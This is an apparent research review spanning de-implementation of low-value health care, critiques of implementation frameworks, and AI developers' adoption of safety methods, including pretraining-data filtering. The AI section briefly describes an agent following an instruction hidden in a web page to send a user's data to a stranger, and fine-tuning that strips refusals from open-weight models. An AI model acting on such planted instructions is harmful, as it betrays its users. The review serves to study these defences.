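Clinicians who knew of the tools but ignored them followed the trial far less often than those who had never heard of them. The two groups should have been similar if the tools had caused the higher rate among users. The most likely explanation is that clinicians who had already decided to keep using splints saw no need for a leaflet about bandages. Of those who knew of the tools, 57% followed the trial, compared with 50% of those who did not, a difference of 7 percentage points with a confidence interval of about −11 to 26. The survey therefore does not show whether the tools helped. Sending the tools first to a randomly chosen half of the departments would have been a much better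 test.

### Whether stopping is the reverse of starting

Norton and Chambers suggest that several barriers are more or less unique to de-implementation, including the fear of doing too little. Patients worry about a missed diagnosis and doctors about a lawsuit, while the harm from doing too much is easy to overlook. *Trends in Low-Value Health Service Use and Spending* reports that about one in 1,000 antibiotic prescriptions is associated with a complication serious enough for an emergency visit. A doctor who wrote 500 unnecessary prescriptions a year would average one such case every two years, and might never hear about it.

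Payment can also discourage stopping. A hospital that charges for each scan loses income when it does fewer, and *Why Reducing Low-Value Care Fails to Bend the Cost Curve* argues that the lost payments will far exceed the savings. Professional identity may also be a barrier. In the FORCE survey, some clinicians reported resistance from the support workers who apply plaster casts, and slower change where the orthopaedic team controlled the guideline.

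Clinicians in the survey named patients' expectations more often than any other barrier, though only 17 of the 113 did so. These expectations can change. In the trial, only 57 of the 489 children in the bandage group (12%) later changed to rigid support. However, the families most opposed to a bandage had already refused to take part, so clinicians are likely to meet more objections in ordinary practice.

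These barriers (loss of income, patients' wishes and threats to a professional role) can also block new practices, and the CFIR and the Theoretical Domains Framework already cover money and professional roles. It is unclear whether such barriers matter more when the aim is to stop a practice.

*Determinants of the de-implementation of low-value care* (Parsons Leigh, Sypes and colleagues, 2022) found 437 mentions of barriers in 172 articles. The most common barrier was a lack of credible evidence against the practice (90 mentions), followed by entrenched habits and resistance to change (43). Patients' demands had 28 mentions and the perceived risk of stopping had 13. The two most common barriers could equally be reasons not to start something new. However, the counts show how often authors raised a barrier, not how much it mattered, and more than half the articles were editorials, reviews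 or other work without original data. The paper also cites a review of 101 papers in which patients' expectations and fear of malpractice claims were prominent.

Studies that directly compare starting and stopping a practice have looked at the techniques researchers choose, which are only indirect evidence about barriers. In *Changing behaviour, ‘more or less’*, Patey, Grimshaw and Francis (2021) compared 178 programmes. Those meant to stop a practice were more likely to suggest a substitute behaviour, monitor clinicians without giving them feedback, or change the social environment, for instance by requiring a colleague's approval. Programmes meant to start a practice were more likely to use feedback, but this difference probably reflects the choice of studies, because 71% of the articles on starting a practice came from a review of feedback, compared with 26% of those on stopping one.

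Duncan, Patey and colleagues avoided this problem in *Trends in behaviour change techniques for implementing and de-implementing healthcare practices* (2026) by using only trials of feedback. They examined 732 behaviours that the trial researchers wanted to increase and 179 that the researchers wanted to decrease, and found much the same techniques in both groups. Comparison with peers, for example, featured in 61% of the first group and 60% of the second. This could mean that the same techniques suit both purposes, or that the people who design the feedback have not thought about the difference.

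*Topics for implementation research*, a study of Dutch researchers and practitioners, still lists whether de-implementation has its own determinants as unclear. It therefore makes sense to start with the usual checklists, then ask people what they fear will happen if they stop, what they would do instead, and who would lose money or work.

### Lists, feedback and education

The best-known attempt to reduce unnecessary care is Choosing Wisely, a campaign that an American medical foundation launched in 2012. It has since spread to more than 30 countries. Professional societies publish short lists of tests and treatments that doctors and patients should question. *Implementing a Multifaceted Intervention among Internal Medicine Residents* describes a Swiss list for hospitals that includes daily blood tests for patients whose condition has not changed and benzodiazepine sedatives for older adults.

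The lists seem to have had little effect on their own. *Trends in Low-Value Health Service Use and Spending* followed more than 21 million Medicare patients from 2014 to 2018, and found that the share who received any of 32 low-value services fell only marginally and that spending on them did not fall substantially. The study had no comparison group that the campaign did not reach, so use might have risen without the campaign. But one would expect only small changes from a list, because it spreads advice without changing how anyone works. Levinson and Leis add that the first lists emphasised "easy wins" that were not the largest sources of waste.

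More active strategies work better. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* (Raudasoja, Parpia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 140 randomised trials, more than half of them about antibiotics, and was able to combine the results of 69. The table shows the main results compared with no strategy.

| Strategy | Trials | Odds ratio for low-value care (95% confidence interval) | Estimated relative change | Certainty of evidence |
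|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educating clinicians | 11 | 0.86 (0.72 to 1.03) | −10% | Low |
| Audit and feedback | 6 | 0.82 (0.67 to 1.00) | −13% | Low |
| Educating patients | 4 | 0.70 (0.30 to 1.66) | −16% | Low |
| Educating clinicians, plus feedback | 20 | 0.73 (0.63 to 0.84) | −23% | Moderate |
| Educating clinicians and patients | 10 | 0.64 (0.50 to 0.83) | −30% | Low |
| Educating both, plus feedback | 5 | 0.57 (0.33 to 1.00) | −34% | Low |

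Feedback alone cut low-value care by 4 percentage points. Raudasoja and colleagues cite an earlier review of ten studies, seven of them randomised, that found the same reduction in antibiotic prescribing when doctors were shown how they compared with their peers. That figure lies between the median and the average gain in Cochrane's review of feedback for any purpose, so stopping a practice does not look much harder than making other changes. The comparison is rough because the reviews cover different practices. Also, about a fifth of the behaviours in the Cochrane trials that Duncan and colleagues examined were ones to be reduced.

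Average effects poorly predict the result in any one place. For clinician education with feedback, the odds ratio expected in a new setting ranges from 0.41 to 1.30, so the odds of low-value care could fall by more than half or rise. Trials that randomised whole practices or other groups found a clear effect (odds ratio 0.65), while trials that randomised individuals found none (1.00). Contamination between colleagues in different trial arms may explain part of this gap. Tailoring a strategy to local conditions made no credible difference.

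Changing how a clinic works may do more to stop ineffective practices than teaching its staff. *Effectiveness of de-implementation of low-value healthcare practices* (Kien, Daxenbichler and colleagues, 2024) examined 46 systematic reviews and found changes to infrastructure and workflow among the most promising approaches, although the experts who rated the ERIC strategies had ranked such changes last. The review mostly counted how many studies found a significant effect, so it gives little indication of how large the effects were. *Physician-suggested strategies for deimplementing low-value care in Swedish primary care* (Augustsson Öfverström, Ingvarsson and colleagues, 2026) asked 441 doctors what would help. Most of the strategies they suggested needed a decision by the regional health organisation or a national body, and the researchers judged that individual doctors could start only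 two of them.

### Substitution and missed care

Practitioners may replace one poor practice with another. A doctor who stops ordering scans for back pain may prescribe opioids to reassure the same patients. Norton and Chambers also warn that patients may lose trust in their doctors and then miss care they need. Organisations can also stop practices that work. According to *So what?*, American state health departments end almost 40% of their evidence-based programmes when they should continue them.

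A fall in the total use of a practice can hide all these problems. In the invented example below, a clinic sees 1,000 patients with back pain before its campaign against unnecessary scans and 1,000 after it, and 100 in each group need a scan.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All scans | 300 | 200 |
| Unnecessary scans | 210 | 130 |
| Patients who needed a scan but did not get one | 10 | 30 |
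| Opioid prescriptions | 50 | 90 |

The clinic would have cut scans by a third and avoided 80 unnecessary ones, but 20 more patients would have missed a scan they needed, and 40 more would have left with an opioid. A count of scans would miss these harms, so the clinic has to decide before the campaign which treatments are likely to replace scans, record those treatments along with the scans, and check a sample of unscanned patients to see whether they needed a scan. It also needs a comparison clinic, because opioid prescribing might have risen without the campaign.

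Few researchers collect such data. Of the 140 trials that Raudasoja and colleagues found, 122 measured the total volume of a practice, but only 17 measured appropriate care and 14 measured health outcomes. The results from these few trials were mostly reassuring. One trial suggested a possible fall in appropriate care, and none found worse health.

The FORCE trial did measure side effects of the change. On the first day, 83% of children in the bandage group took painkillers, compared with 78% in the rigid-support group. During the six weeks of follow-up, 11% of the bandage group and 5% of the rigid-support group went back to hospital to have their bandage, splint or cast changed. A hospital that switched 1,000 children to bandages could therefore expect about 60 more of these visits, but it would have fewer routine appointments to offer.

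## Whether the frameworks improve practice: criticisms and replies

Starting with a checklist of barriers makes sense only if people who use one introduce or stop practices more successfully than people who rely on experience. Much of the doubt about whether they do comes from implementation researchers themselves.

### More than a hundred frameworks

Wang, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *A scoping review of implementation science theories, models, and frameworks*, found 143 theories, models and frameworks, often all called frameworks. Earlier reviews had counted 61 and 159, and Larsson (2024), in *Come together*, puts the current number at up to 200. The totals differ partly because each team used its own rules for what to count. Fifty-two of the 143 are meant to identify barriers and facilitators, so a manager looking for a checklist has many options but little guidance on which to use.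 Only 84 come with step-by-step instructions, and most include no explicit hypothesis that a study could refute.

Researchers seem to choose frameworks largely by habit. Barnden, Snowdon and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective application of theoretical implementation frameworks to improve health care in hospitals*, cite a survey of 223 implementation scientists which found that selection was "often haphazard or driven by convenience or prior exposure". In their own review of 25 hospital projects, they found no explanation of why any project had chosen its framework over another.

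This variety makes results harder to combine. If nurses at three hospitals say they have no time for a new practice, one research team might file the remark under "available resources" in the CFIR, another under "environmental context and resources" in the TDF, and a third under "physical opportunity" in COM-B. A reviewer who wants to know how often lack of time blocks a practice would then have to recode all the interviews, which is possible only if the teams published enough of them.

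In defence of the field, most of these frameworks are rarely used. Donenberg, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *NIH Investment in HIV and Implementation Science*, examined 226 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made in the 2024 fiscal year. The grants named 36 frameworks, but the CFIR appeared in 37% of the grants, RE-AIM in 34%, and the next most common, Proctor and colleagues' implementation outcomes, in 15%. Eighty-seven grants named more than one framework, which can be reasonable, since the CFIR and RE-AIM serve different purposes. In *Dissemination and Implementation Theories, Models, or Frameworks Utilized in International Aging Research* (2026), five frameworks accounted for more than half of 575 citations. Someone who learns a handful can therefore follow much of the literature, though not in every research area. *From participation to systematization* (2026)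 found 45 frameworks that each appeared in only one of the 83 evaluations of community mental health programmes it examined.

Settling on a few frameworks is also risky. *Too deductive too soon?* (2026) credits frameworks with giving a scattered field a shared vocabulary, but warns that an early consensus may rest on limited evidence. *The potential of programme theory in bridging the evidence into practice gap* (2025) suggests that researchers develop a theory of how, why and for whom each programme works, borrowing from existing frameworks where they help. This could suit a single project well, but separate theories might make results even harder to combine across projects. More simply, Barnden and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a new framework should first identify the gap it fills.

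### Naming a framework and using it

Naming a framework in a grant application does not show that the researchers will use it. Donenberg's team worked mainly from abstracts and statements of aims, and had trouble coding them because researchers use terms such as "implementation outcome" and "implementation strategy" inconsistently. Even the NIH paper at one point mistakenly expands the E and A in RE-AIM as "evaluation" and "acceptability" instead of "effectiveness" and "adoption".

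*The use of implementation science theoretical approaches* (Atzmon, Crowther and colleagues, 2025) examined how deeply 37 hybrid type 1 trials had used frameworks. Twenty-eight trials named at least one framework, giving 41 cases in total. The reviewers judged that the framework was applied in 32 of these cases, used to a limited extent in seven, and only cited in two. This is far deeper use than earlier reviews found for the CFIR and the Knowledge-to-Action framework. But a trial counted as applying a framework if it used about half of the framework's constructs, for instance in its interview questions. And because type 1 trials test a treatment rather than a way of getting it adopted, they cannot show whether the framework improved adoption.

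Researchers who run hybrid trials probably know the frameworks better than most. Elsewhere, use is much rarer:

- In *Trends in guideline implementation* (2022), 25 of 118 studies used a theory or framework.
- In *Implementation of diabetes prevention programs into clinical practice and community settings* (2025), 79% of studies had none.
- In *A systematic review of the use of theory in randomized controlled trials*, which covered 140 trials of audit and feedback, only 13 reported using a theory to design the feedback.

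Researchers were already arguing in 2006 about whether frameworks improve results. In *Designing theoretically-informed implementation interventions*, the ICEBeRG group argued for using theory. It cited a pooled analysis of programmes to reduce risky sexual behaviour, in which those based on theory had a reliable effect on self-reported behaviour and those based on clinicians' intuition did not. In a reply with the same main title, Bhattacharyya, Reeves and colleagues (2006) objected that a theory does not necessarily make it easier to judge whether a result will hold in another hospital. They also saw no clear way to turn a theory reliably into a programme.

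Twenty years later, the evidence still does not settle the argument. Reviews of programmes to change adults' own health habits have mostly found no advantage for those based on theory. For hospitals, the best source is a review of 25 projects by Barnden and colleagues. All but one of the projects improved care, but 21 only compared care before and after, with no comparison group, and only two were randomised. The gains were larger in the projects without a comparison group, which suggests that care was partly improving anyway, and Barnden and colleagues suspect that some failures went unpublished. No framework did better than the others. Because every project used a framework, the results cannot show how the hospitals would have done without one.

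*Evaluation of a Theory-Informed Implementation Intervention* reports a randomised trial of a theory-based strategy for improving how GPs treat acute low back pain. The strategy produced small changes in what GPs intended to do, compared with sending them the guideline. As in the Australian trials on stroke and head injury, nobody tested an equally intensive strategy designed without theory, so the extra effort alone could explain the difference.

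Supporters often blame disappointing results on too little theory or on careless use of it. *Strategies to implement multifactorial falls prevention interventions in community-dwelling older persons* (2023) gives this explanation some support. Twelve of the studies it reviewed used a theory, model or framework to develop their programmes, but none clearly described how they turned it into practical steps. But this explanation cannot account for every failure, since the Australian stroke strategy failed despite its well-documented use of the TDF.

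### A second gap between research and practice

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and then explain why. *Promises and pitfalls in implementation science from the perspective of US-based researchers* (Beidas, Dorsey and colleagues, 2022) describes a pre-mortem that ten mid-career researchers conducted on their own field. Four of their six explanations for its imagined failure were that "we recreated the research-to-practice gap", that the field had not improved the population's health, that its strategies were too complicated, and that its timetables did not suit the organisations it worked with.

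Beidas and colleagues attribute these problems mostly to incentives. Funders and reviewers like novelty, so researchers keep inventing strategies and design them for the largest theoretical effect, with too little thought for what a clinic can afford. Few people can teach a strategy that is complex and proprietary. By the time a study ends, the clinic may have changed so much that the results are no longer useful. Beidas and colleagues find only a few cases where the field has had a broad effect, such as the spread of patient safety checklists.

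*So what?* explains why researchers are unlikely to fix this on their own. Universities promote people for papers and grants, which are easy to count, while benefits to society often appear only after a project ends and are hard to trace to one piece of research. The paper proposes that the field pay more attention to how quickly research reaches people, whether practices last, whether useless ones disappear and whether the benefits are fairly shared.

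Even a good set of measures can miss an important effect. In Haiti, Paul Farmer treated people with HIV without sophisticated laboratory tests and reported the results without a comparison group. According to *So what?*, nobody adopted his original model on a larger scale. A count of clinics using it would therefore have shown a failure, but his work helped to convince people in global health that HIV could be treated without highly specialised doctors, and large international investments followed.

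Larsson, who writes about public health, points out that practitioners far outnumber implementation researchers and introduce new programmes whether or not they have heard of implementation science. Practitioners know few of the frameworks and seldom have time to read research. He proposes joint courses, mixed teams of researchers and practitioners, simpler research methods, and networks for sharing experience. Most of these would take time that practitioners lack, so managers would have to set hours aside.

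One answer to the whole criticism is that practitioners do not need to know the frameworks. A doctor can prescribe a drug correctly without having read the trial, and a hospital manager can send out good feedback reports without having heard of the ERIC list. Researchers can also do the technical work for them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a team at Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, used Implementation Mapping to develop five strategies for getting patients positioned face down, which can ease their symptoms. Beidas and colleagues cite this as an example of researchers responding quickly to a hospital's needs, but do not report how many more patients were positioned that way.

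This answer works only if the findings reach managers in a usable form, and neither the pre-mortem nor Larsson's article measures how often they do. The pre-mortem's ten researchers described an imagined failure, and no practitioners took part. Implementation researchers could use their own methods to measure how often findings reach managers. For example, they could collect feedback reports from a random sample of hospitals and count how many compare clinicians with top performers, a feature that Cochrane's review linked to larger effects.

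### Political questions treated as technical ones

Claypool and Neiman (2026), in *What are we doing here?*, make a different objection. They spent long periods observing researchers testing behavioural programmes, Neiman in Australian digital mental health and Claypool in an American trial for people leaving jail. Researchers on both projects privately worried that their work avoided a more urgent problem.

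The Australian team was designing an app to help junior doctors look after their mental health. A psychologist suggested letting the doctors log their working hours and compare them with a recommended maximum, because long hours were the biggest risk factor for depression in this group. A senior administrator called the idea "a bit of a political risk". The state health ministry employed the doctors and funded the study. The meeting moved on, and the team left the feature out.

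Analysts using CFIR to study the app would probably have overlooked whether it should be built at all. They would have asked what stops junior doctors from using it, and might have recorded long hours as a lack of time, to which the obvious response is a shorter exercise. If a doctor had said that working less would help more than any app, they could have recorded this as low relative advantage, a barrier to using the app, when it may be a reason not to build one.

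In the American trial, a private company charged inmates for every message, so many could not afford to stay in touch with the staff who were meant to help them on release. The project manager encouraged the lead researchers to write a newspaper article against such charges. One of these researchers feared that any advocacy would damage relations with the jails, which the trial needed for recruitment.

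He had a reasonable case. If the jails had withdrawn, the inmates would still have paid for messages and would also have lost the trial's help in finding treatment. Claypool and Neiman accept that this kind of conflict also occurs outside implementation science, and two projects cannot show how common it is. They propose that research teams hold regular discussions where people can raise concerns anonymously and without fear of reprisal. This might have led people to raise the question of working hours, but the ministry would still have been paying for the app. A funder that did not employ the doctors would have dealt with the conflict more directly.

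The field has begun to pay more attention to politics. The 2022 CFIR added constructs for the outer setting, and Claypool and Neiman note growing interest in how policies are put into effect. But Wang and colleagues found that frameworks gave little attention to the wider social and political context, and *So what?* describes policy implementation as understudied. It is also harder to study, because researchers have less control over timing, and ideology and special interests affect the result.

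A related criticism concerns where the frameworks come from. Of the 37 trials that Atzmon and colleagues reviewed, 68% took place in North America and 14% in Africa, and almost all the experts behind the ERIC list worked in the United States. Suppose a rural clinic depends on a foreign donor for its drugs. The CFIR covers this barrier under financing, but the strategies that the ERIC experts rated most highly, such as audit and feedback, would not secure the clinic's drug supply. Beidas and colleagues mention that researchers have adapted the CFIR for low- and middle-income countries. Others have questioned whose knowledge the field treats as credible.

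Local knowledge can matter even when adoption goes well. *So what?* warns that smokeless stoves could expose African families to more mosquito-borne disease, because smoke from indoor cooking keeps mosquitoes away even though it damages people's lungs. An evaluator who only counted stoves would miss any such harm, which residents might have predicted.

### What has failed and what nobody has tested

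The clearest failures involve particular uses of the frameworks. A strategy built on the TDF did not improve stroke care, and readiness scores have often failed to predict what organisations did next. These results show that following a framework does not ensure adoption, but they don't show that frameworks are useless, because the same teams might have done worse without them.

None of the studies described here randomly assigned planning teams to work with or without a framework. Such a trial would need a separate team for each hospital. If one team used the CFIR to write a plan for 50 clinics and another wrote a plan for 50 more without it, the trial would compare only two plans, and the better one might have come from the better team. As with tailoring, detecting a small advantage could take hundreds of hospitals.

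A cheaper study could test the first step alone. Researchers could interview staff at several clinics before a launch and give the transcripts to 40 teams, half using the CFIR and half using only their own judgement. Each team would list the five barriers it considered most serious. The clinics would then launch, and observers who had not seen the lists would record what held them back. If both groups predicted the barriers equally well, managers would have little reason to learn the CFIR's 48 constructs for that purpose.

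## Whether AI developers adopt safety methods, and the reasons they give

It is much harder to measure the adoption of AI safety methods than of health practices, which researchers can track by counting prescriptions, referrals or clinics. AI safety methods are techniques or procedures meant to reduce the harm an AI system may cause, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data or testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon. AI developers, the organisations that train models or build products on them, mostly decide for themselves what to reveal about this work. Outsiders can count the documents that developers publish, but they seldom see the work behind them.

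Adoption also differs between kinds of developer. Some companies train frontier models, the most capable of their time. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Many more build products on another company's models.

### Counts of documents and tests

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies each promised to publish a safety framework, which sets out how a company will test its most capable models and what it will do if the risks are severe. Eight had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, graded nine leading companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on how openly they document their models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng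 and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 AI agents, which are products that carry out tasks such as filling in forms or updating records with little supervision.

| Practice | Count | Date of evidence | What the count shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, among companies that promised one | 12 of 20 | Late 2025 | A document |
| Safety framework, among leading developers | 5 of 9 | June 2026 | A document |
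| Reported tests of biological or chemical risk for the main model | 5 of 9 | June 2026 | An activity, as the company describes it |
| Controlled trial of whether the main model helps people do harm | 0 of 9 | June 2026 | An activity |
| Openness about models | Average of 41 points out of 100 at 13 companies | 2025 | Documents |
| Internal safety results for an AI agent | 5 of 30 | December 2025 | A document about an activity |
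| Safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 of 30 | December 2025 | A document |

None of these counts measures an effect, such as fewer accidents or attacks.

The counts also depend on definitions. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, kept by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists only six Seoul signatories without a framework. The other two in the count of eight appear to be IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI on its devices. IBM also scored 95 for openness, the highest in that index's history, while the other 12 companies averaged about 36. A company can evidently document its models thoroughly without publishing a plan for severe risks, so neither kind of document can be used to measure adoption of safety methods in general.

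### Companies that train frontier models

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks and reported tests of biological or chemical risk. Counting the companies that report tests does not show how the tests affected their decisions, which varied. Meta judged that its Muse Spark model would pose a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and released it with safeguards that, by its own assessment, reduced the risk to moderate or lower. xAI published test results for Grok 4.1 without assigning a level of risk, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release.

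OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. The tests could inform the public release, but they came too late to guide the start of internal use.

It is difficult to check whether companies follow their safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria. The frameworks scored low, and many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that no standardised external audits exist. Researchers can measure the fidelity of a talking therapy by comparing recordings of sessions with a manual, but for AI safety frameworks they usually have neither a record of what the company did nor precise instructions to compare it with.

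Companies can also back away from what they have adopted. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. All four still have a framework, so the count of five out of nine does not reflect this change.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made to the American government in 2023 and 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten averaged 40.7%. The Forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, which may have helped its members. But companies with large safety teams may be both more likely to join and better able to comply.

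Companies can also appear not to have adopted a safety method when they are keeping it secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft. The low score for theft protection may partly reflect what companies chose not to disclose, since anyone can look for a watermark but companies rarely publish details of their security.

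### Developers of open-weight models

The four companies without a framework in the institute's index are DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, all known for open-weight models. None reported details of biological or chemical tests for the model assessed. Three of the four are Chinese, so the figures cannot show how much of the apparent sharp divide between open and closed developers is due to releasing open weights and how much to working in China.

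The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments because they look to government rules instead. Those rules include a requirement for security assessments before release. However, the institute found no binding national rule that explicitly covers the risks of frontier models, so a company could comply fully without doing the tests that its American competitors report.

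Z.ai published one relevant result, a 43.2% score for its GLM-5 model on CyberGym, which tests whether AI can find security flaws in real software. Z.ai presented the score as a measure of ability, while Anthropic uses the same test to assess risk. The institute did not count Z.ai's result as a risk assessment, which is reasonable because a score does not show that anyone considered what criminals could do with the model. However, Z.ai already has some of the data an assessment would need.

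### Firms that build on others' models

Most of the 30 agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Staufer's team looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries (56%). The missing share was highest for agents sold to businesses (66%) and lowest for chat products (44%). The team found only four safety reports written for a particular agent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published all four, and none covered an agent whose developer used another company's model.

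A report on the underlying model does not fill this gap, because an agent's safety also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. A model that refuses to write malicious code may still follow an instruction hidden in a web page and send a user's data to a stranger.

Staufer and colleagues left an entry empty when they found no public information, so some of these firms may test their agents privately. HubSpot, for example, reported that an outside company had tried to break into its Breeze agents but gave no methods or results. The researchers gave all 30 companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four sent substantive comments. Makers of tools for building agents also tend to leave safeguards to their customers, whose choices the index does not cover.

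### Reasons practitioners give

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of practitioners' reasons. It reviews 161 studies of people working on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" includes fairness, privacy and the ability to explain a model's decisions, as well as safety. Of the studies, 106 used interviews (with an average of 27 participants), 28 used surveys, and only two ran controlled experiments.

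Three barriers came up most often:

- *Lack of organisational support* appeared in more than 120 papers. Teams had too few staff and too little time, and leaders resisted work that would delay a launch.
- *Lack of knowledge and training* also appeared in more than 120. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what the measures meant.
- *Methods that do not fit the work* appeared in more than 100. In a survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, organisations struggled to apply published guidelines because these did not correspond to particular stages of development.

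These counts, like those of barriers to de-implementation, do not measure how much each barrier mattered. Without experiments, the studies cannot show whether more staff or training would lead companies to use more methods. Practitioners may also find it easier to blame a lack of time than to admit they doubt a method or do not understand it.

The review does find progress. Before 2022, many practitioners had never heard of the public toolkits for checking fairness, whereas studies since 2023 often describe people using and adapting them. Different samples could explain part of this change, but 26 practitioners whom one researcher interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 thought AI ethics had become more important. Practitioners said they won managers' support by citing customer demand, the company's reputation and present or future regulation. Some worried that the work would turn into box-ticking.

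These findings may not carry over to dangerous-capability tests at a frontier company. Most of the studies concern older AI that makes predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay, and only nine included participants from Asia. Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier companies but say access to practitioners is a significant constraint. The reviewers also have ties to the field they assess. Five of the nine work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed.

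Frontier companies publicly cite competition as a reason to apply their safety frameworks less strictly. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, the frameworks allow this when competitors do not take similar precautions. A company may see little benefit in pausing alone if it expects its rivals to continue. However, companies may also have reasons that they do not state publicly.

*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reports interviews with 19 practitioners at firms that build on others' models, in fields such as health care, law and education. The practitioners had to judge qualities that are hard to define, specific to one product and not measured by standard tests. A law firm's AI assistant, for instance, could pass a general safety test and still leave out a clause that matters to a client.

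### Why the NIST framework is hard to adopt

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI. Earlier work suggested that more organisations know the framework than adopt it, and *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) investigates where adoption fails.

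The study had a language model play four roles at an imaginary lender, from senior executive to the person who runs the AI system. Each role faced three problems with each of two AI systems, one that scores loan applicants and one that assists the staff who assess them. The model gave five answers for each combination, 120 in total, and a language model then scored them.

All 120 answers turned the framework into sensible tasks for the role. The scorer then judged whether these tasks would help the organisation notice problems, make decisions or correct mistakes. All 30 answers for senior executives passed, as did 18 of 30 for executives in charge of a business line, six for middle managers and three for the people running the system. Only 22 of the 120 answers seemed likely to reduce risk, 17 of them about the scoring model and five about the assistant.

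Simons and Broniatowski conclude that the people who see a problem often lack the authority to fix it. Suppose an employee at a lender notices that loan officers are copying an AI assistant's reasons for refusing applicants without reading them. The employee can record the problem, as the framework advises, but only an executive can suspend the assistant. If the record never reaches the executive, the lender has formally followed the framework without fixing the problem.

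The simulation adds little evidence for this explanation, though it is plausible and fits the complaints about leadership in the review by Deng's team. An answer could get a high score only if it connected the problem to someone with authority, so the scoring put junior roles at a disadvantage. The language model may also have repeated common ideas about how companies work. The very small p-values show only that the model's answers differed by role. Simons and Broniatowski say that the simulation does not predict how real people would behave, and they propose testing their ideas with real teams.

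### When not using a method is reasonable

A developer may also decline to use a method because it does not work well enough. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) is an interview study about tools for detecting demeaning or stereotyped output. It distinguishes tools that do not meet practitioners' needs from some useful tools that practitioners did not use because of practical and institutional barriers. More training or staff time might help with those barriers, but a tool that does not meet practitioners' needs has to be improved or replaced.

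Even people who build safety tests have doubts about them. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. They found a gap between the benchmarks' intended purpose and their usefulness for assessing products in use. Two difficulties are that human raters disagree about what counts as unsafe and that results may not hold outside the test. Five interviews are too few to show how common these doubts are, but both difficulties are good reasons for a company to hesitate to use the benchmarks.

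A test also becomes less informative once models get nearly everything right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96% on a set of 35 hacking exercises, and the company reports that the latest models score near the maximum on tests of this type. A developer that dropped the exercises would do worse on a checklist of safety tests but lose little information about how dangerous its newest model is.

The American study of recommended care compared care with indicators of good care, so missing care counted as a shortfall. Researchers who count AI developers' practices have no comparable indicators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes even the effectiveness of safety frameworks, the practice researchers have counted most carefully, as uncertain. A researcher would need evidence that a method reduces harm in the kind of system a developer makes before treating its absence as an evidence-practice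 gap.

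## Which tools could diagnose why an AI safety method is not adopted

Researchers have already tried some implementation tools on people who build software. Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues (2022), in *DASP*, used COM-B to ask why programmers neglect security. They interviewed 19 engineers and nine security specialists and listed 33 things that could lead programmers to adopt security practices. Programming takes little physical strength, so they replaced COM-B's physical capability with technical and non-technical skills. They found the engineers through their own industry contacts, and the interviews cannot show whether acting on the list would lead anyone to write safer code.

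*Applying Normalization Process Theory to Explain Large-Scale Agile Transformations* (2020) uses that theory to examine how software organisations adopt agile methods, in which teams plan and revise their work in short cycles. *Behavior Matters* (2024) relates COM-B and the TDF to data science, and argues that people who build machine-learning models need more motivation to check the wider effects of decisions based on those models.

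None of these three works applies the CFIR to a company that trains AI models. The diagnosis below is a new application of the tools to one AI safety method, filtering hazardous material out of a model's pretraining data. It is based on public documents instead of interviews, and nobody has tested it.

### What filtering does to a model

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining on a huge collection of text. Its developer can later train it to refuse dangerous questions, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can undo this with some further training, known as fine-tuning. Filtering removes hazardous text before pretraining, so the model never learns it.

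O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) with and without texts on biology topics that stood in for knowledge about biological weapons. The filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist. The list had about 6,000 terms, according to a summary, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work. More than 90% of documents passed this step. A small language model then judged the rest, using 0.83% as much computing as training the main model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. At $4 per chip-hour, it would cost 80 × 36 × $4 = $11,520.

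The strictest version of the filter skipped the second step and removed every document the blocklist had flagged, 8.42% of the pretraining collection. The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. But they could still use hazardous information in the prompt, and no defence withstood such prompts combined with fine-tuning.

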